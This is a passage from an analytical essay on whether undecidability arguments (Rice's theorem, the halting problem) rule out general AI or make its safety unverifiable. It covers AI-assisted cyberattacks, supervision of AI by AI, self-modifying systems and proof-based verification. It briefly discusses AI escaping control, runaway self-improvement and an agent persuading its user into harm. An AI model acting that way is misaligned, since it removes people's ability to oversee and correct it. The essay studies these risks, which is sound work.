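If general AI is still a long way off, scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index should level off well before agents can complete most projects, or models should keep failing at work that has no checkable answer. So far, scores on the index have risen sharply instead, though the results from METR and Epoch AI give some support to the view that general AI is far off. That view was easier to defend in October 2025, when the best agent completed one project in forty, than it is now.

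The undecidability argument has no such consequences. Every benchmark is finite and therefore decidable, so the argument is compatible with any score, and even a score of zero wouldn't confirm it. When an agent botches an animation that a freelancer finished in two days, undecidability can't be the reason, because a program could have produced the freelancer's exact file. To connect the theorem with the evidence, a defender would have to name in advance a kind of task at which people reliably succeed and every possible program must keep failing.

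## What the argument means for AI risk

If no machine can ever match people, there may seem to be no reason to fear one. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. A summary of the book in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023) calls the widespread fear of AI "founded on an error", because no machine could be more powerful than people or "will" a takeover. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) says that every AI application rests on human intentions, so machines have no will of their own and AI will never become uncontrollable. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still call it hyperbole to say that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction.

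They believe general AI is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain, but someone who accepts the undecidability argument could reason in the same way:

1. Only a general AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. General AI is impossible.
3. So AI will not cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on premise 1 as much as on premise 2, but premise 1 usually goes unstated.

### Harm without general intelligence

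A system is general if it can do many different things, but a few abilities may be enough to do great damage. Software that finds security holes faster than anyone can fix them is dangerous even if it can't learn a board game. It doesn't need super-Turing powers either, because an attacker can break into a hospital's computers by finding one flaw in one system, without having to decide for every possible program whether it has flaws.

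Software can escape human control and do harm without having a will of its own. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The only intentions behind it were human, but it infected the same machines again and again until thousands of them became unusable, which Morris apparently hadn't wanted.

Today's AI systems, though limited, can help people carry out cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software designed to run AI agents for authorised security tests and combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

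According to the NCSC, the attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, and the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. But the attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. That matters because a method that rarely works can still do a lot of damage if someone tries it often enough. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who makes ten attempts will probably achieve nothing, but ten thousand attempts should produce about ten successes. AI also helps defenders. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says people can now find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever.

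These attacks disprove premise 1 for serious harm, but they fall far short of human extinction. People chose the targets, and ordinary security measures still work. Landgrebe and Smith could argue that destroying humanity would be a different kind of task, because an AI would have to overcome years of resistance in situations nobody had foreseen, which they think machines can't handle.

That is a reasonable argument about one route to extinction, in which an AI fights humanity alone, but there may be others. A virus has no intelligence, and an AI that helped somebody design a deadly one would only need to be good at biology. Nobody knows exactly which abilities an extinction-level catastrophe would require, so a proof that machines will always lack some human ability wouldn't rule out such a catastrophe.

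Limited ability can also be dangerous. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written code often causes outages, citing failures at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. If they are right that AI copes badly with new situations, that is a reason to be careful about what we let it control.

### No program can check every program

Undecidability does limit the verification of program behaviour, which matters for safety. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this theorem to safety.

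He treats a program's behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs, which may be undefined on inputs where the program never finishes. An "alignment property" P is the set of all behaviours that count as safe, and it must include some behaviours and exclude others. A universal verifier would determine whether any given program's behaviour belongs to P.

Suppose that somebody has built such a verifier, and that deleting a user's files counts as unsafe while running for ever without any output counts as safe. We could then find out whether any program p halts on any input x by writing a new program, M, which does the following:

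1. M simulates p on x, sealed off from everything else on the computer.
2. If the simulation stops, M deletes the user's files.

M is unsafe if p halts on x and safe if it doesn't, so the verifier would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. (For a program that controls a pacemaker, doing nothing would be unsafe. The proof then needs a safe program in step 2 instead of a harmful one, which is how Gumbau Mezquita presents it.)

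As with termination provers, a more cautious verifier is still possible. It could reject every program it can't prove safe, and developers could rewrite the harmless programs it rejects until they pass.

A language model with fixed weights has finitely many states, so the question of whether it ever produces a forbidden output is decidable. The difficulty is that too many texts fit into its context window for anyone to check them one by one.

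Gumbau Mezquita considers a related 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to run AI only on machines that are guaranteed to halt. He agrees that one can in principle check any particular finite system, though it may take far too long. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds in all finite systems. He thinks a general AI needs this stronger guarantee, because it might turn itself into any of those systems. However, if its developers limit how much memory it can ever use, it could turn into only finitely many of them.

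### Certifying that a system is general

*The Relativity of AGI* uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can reliably recognise a general AI. It defines generality relative to a family of tasks, the probability μ of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance Π and a budget B, which limits time, memory and other resources. An agent A has to satisfy nine conditions, including that it adapts to new tasks, benefits from experience and obeys constraints. One of them is breadth:

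$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \geq \theta\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, for example, the agent must score at least 80% on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how often they come up. The paper points out that all nine conditions concern what the agent does, and that some agents satisfy them while others don't. It concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can certify all the agents that qualify and no others.

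But Rice's theorem is about programs with no limit on their running time, and these agents have to stay within a budget. To copy the proof about M, we would need an agent that first simulates p on x and then behaves like a known general AI. If the simulation takes a billion years, the agent exceeds its budget and so isn't a permitted agent. If the agent abandons the simulation in time, its behaviour depends only on what p does within the budget, which we can find out by running p.

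For a finite list of tasks, we could therefore test breadth by running the agent on each task and adding up the probabilities of those it passes. For an infinite list with known probabilities, finitely many tasks account for nearly all of the probability, so testing enough of them shows whether the agent is broad enough, unless it is exactly at the threshold. This might take a lot of computation, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

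A more useful result in the paper is that an agent may stop qualifying when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose it fails 2% of the time and 5% is allowed. If just over 3% of the probability moves to a task it always fails, it no longer meets the standard. The paper calls such changes "arbitrarily small", but its proof needs a shift larger than δ, though 3% is still a small shift. Safety tests have the same problem, because people may use a model in ways the testers rarely tried.

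*The Relativity of AGI* also concludes that plans for repeated self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they require an AI to certify its own generality or that of its successor. But to build a better successor, an AI has to evaluate only the candidates it has built, not every possible agent, and it could do so by testing them. The paper accepts that agents can improve their measured performance this way, so its theorem does not rule out runaway self-improvement.

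### Safety after self-modification

An AI that rewrites its own code raises the question of whether a safe version will be followed by another safe version. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification with a computable rule Φ that turns the code x of each version into the code Φ(x) of the next. Writing φ for the behaviour that a piece of code produces, he considers the set of programs whose safety status stays the same after one step:

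$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}$$

He proves that this set is undecidable if, among other conditions, Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's, so whether a program keeps its safety status is a property of its behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies.

He infers from this that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

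His own example shows that this doesn't follow. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that answers only the input 0 and runs forever on all others. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we can predict without calculation that the next one won't be. The set is undecidable only because it is hard to tell which programs are safe now.

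A different rule does produce the difficulty he describes. A harmless program might only display the text of some other program p, while its update rule replaces it with a program that runs p in isolation and deletes the user's files if p halts. The current version is safe, but the next is dangerous if and only if p halts, which no algorithm can determine for every p. So no algorithm can correctly predict the safety of every upgrade.

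But developers don't have to allow such upgrades. A spelling checker that adds a word to its dictionary every night never stops changing, yet its developers could prove in advance that no new word will ever make it delete a file. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem may no longer apply if developers restrict the permitted modifications, though he expects this to reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. He also stresses that he hasn't shown that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

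Having one AI supervise another doesn't help, in his view. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, while an equally powerful one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Supervision can work when the stronger system can supply a proof, because checking a proof takes much less ability than finding it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. A small program that people have examined carefully can therefore check the work of a far more capable one.

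### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude used this approach in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

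The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically turned these tests into exact mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established this. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

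This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which concerns a checker that must handle every program as written. Claude worked on particular programs, and where a bug made the statement false, it could change the program. The libraries run on general-purpose processors, which can execute any program that fits in memory, so a machine's ability to run arbitrary programs doesn't make every program on it unverifiable.

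According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A library could pass and still give wrong answers without crashing.

### Why safe behaviour is harder to specify

Everyone agrees on what a crash is, and a program can express it precisely. Sometimes engineers have also written down exactly what software should do, as in the published standard for the zlib compression format. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that standard.

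Most software has no such complete description. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that break unstated rules. (An "oracle" here is a way of telling right results from wrong ones, not Turing's imaginary component.) Suppose an online shop lets a customer order minus one television and pays them the price. A proof that the shop's software never crashes would still be correct. To detect the mistake, someone has to know that customers shouldn't be able to do this.

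Nearly all the important rules for a language model are like this. Developers want a model not to deceive people or help them build weapons, but nobody can define deception as exactly as a program crash. Whether an action is harmful may also depend on facts outside the computer. The tools in the recent cyberattacks could send the same commands in an authorised test as in a crime. The only difference would be whether the target's owner had agreed, which no analysis of the program alone can reveal.

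Even with a perfect definition, the proof would be difficult. A programmer usually writes each part of an ordinary program for a purpose, which suggests what to prove about that part. Training produces billions of weights with no stated purpose for each one. One could prove that the software running the model never crashes, but that proof would hold even if the model lied constantly.

Proving things about the ordinary software around the model is more realistic. For example, developers could prove that an agent can't spend more than $100 or contact any address outside an approved list. Such a guarantee would hold whatever the model's output. But an agent allowed to message only its user could still persuade the user to do something harmful.

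### Reassurance and caution from the same theorem

People use undecidability to support opposite conclusions about risk. Some infer that machines will never be intelligent enough to be a serious danger, while Gumbau Mezquita infers that we can never be sure a general AI will stay safe. Both go too far in applying a theorem about all programs. A machine can be dangerous without solving every instance of a problem, and developers can make a system safer even if they can't verify every possible program.

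The two conclusions also rest on incompatible assumptions. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a Turing machine can be generally intelligent, while the undecidability argument is meant to show that it can't. But Rice's theorem holds either way, and it applies to chatbots and hacking tools as much as to general AI. So even if general AI is impossible, there is still no universal method for checking the AI that already exists.

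The case for caution also depends less on undecidability than the reassuring conclusion does. Even if Rice's theorem were false, developers still couldn't prove that a large language model behaves safely, because they can't specify safe behaviour exactly or check all the cases. The reassuring conclusion has no comparable independent support. It holds only if general AI is impossible and every catastrophe would require it, and undecidability establishes neither.
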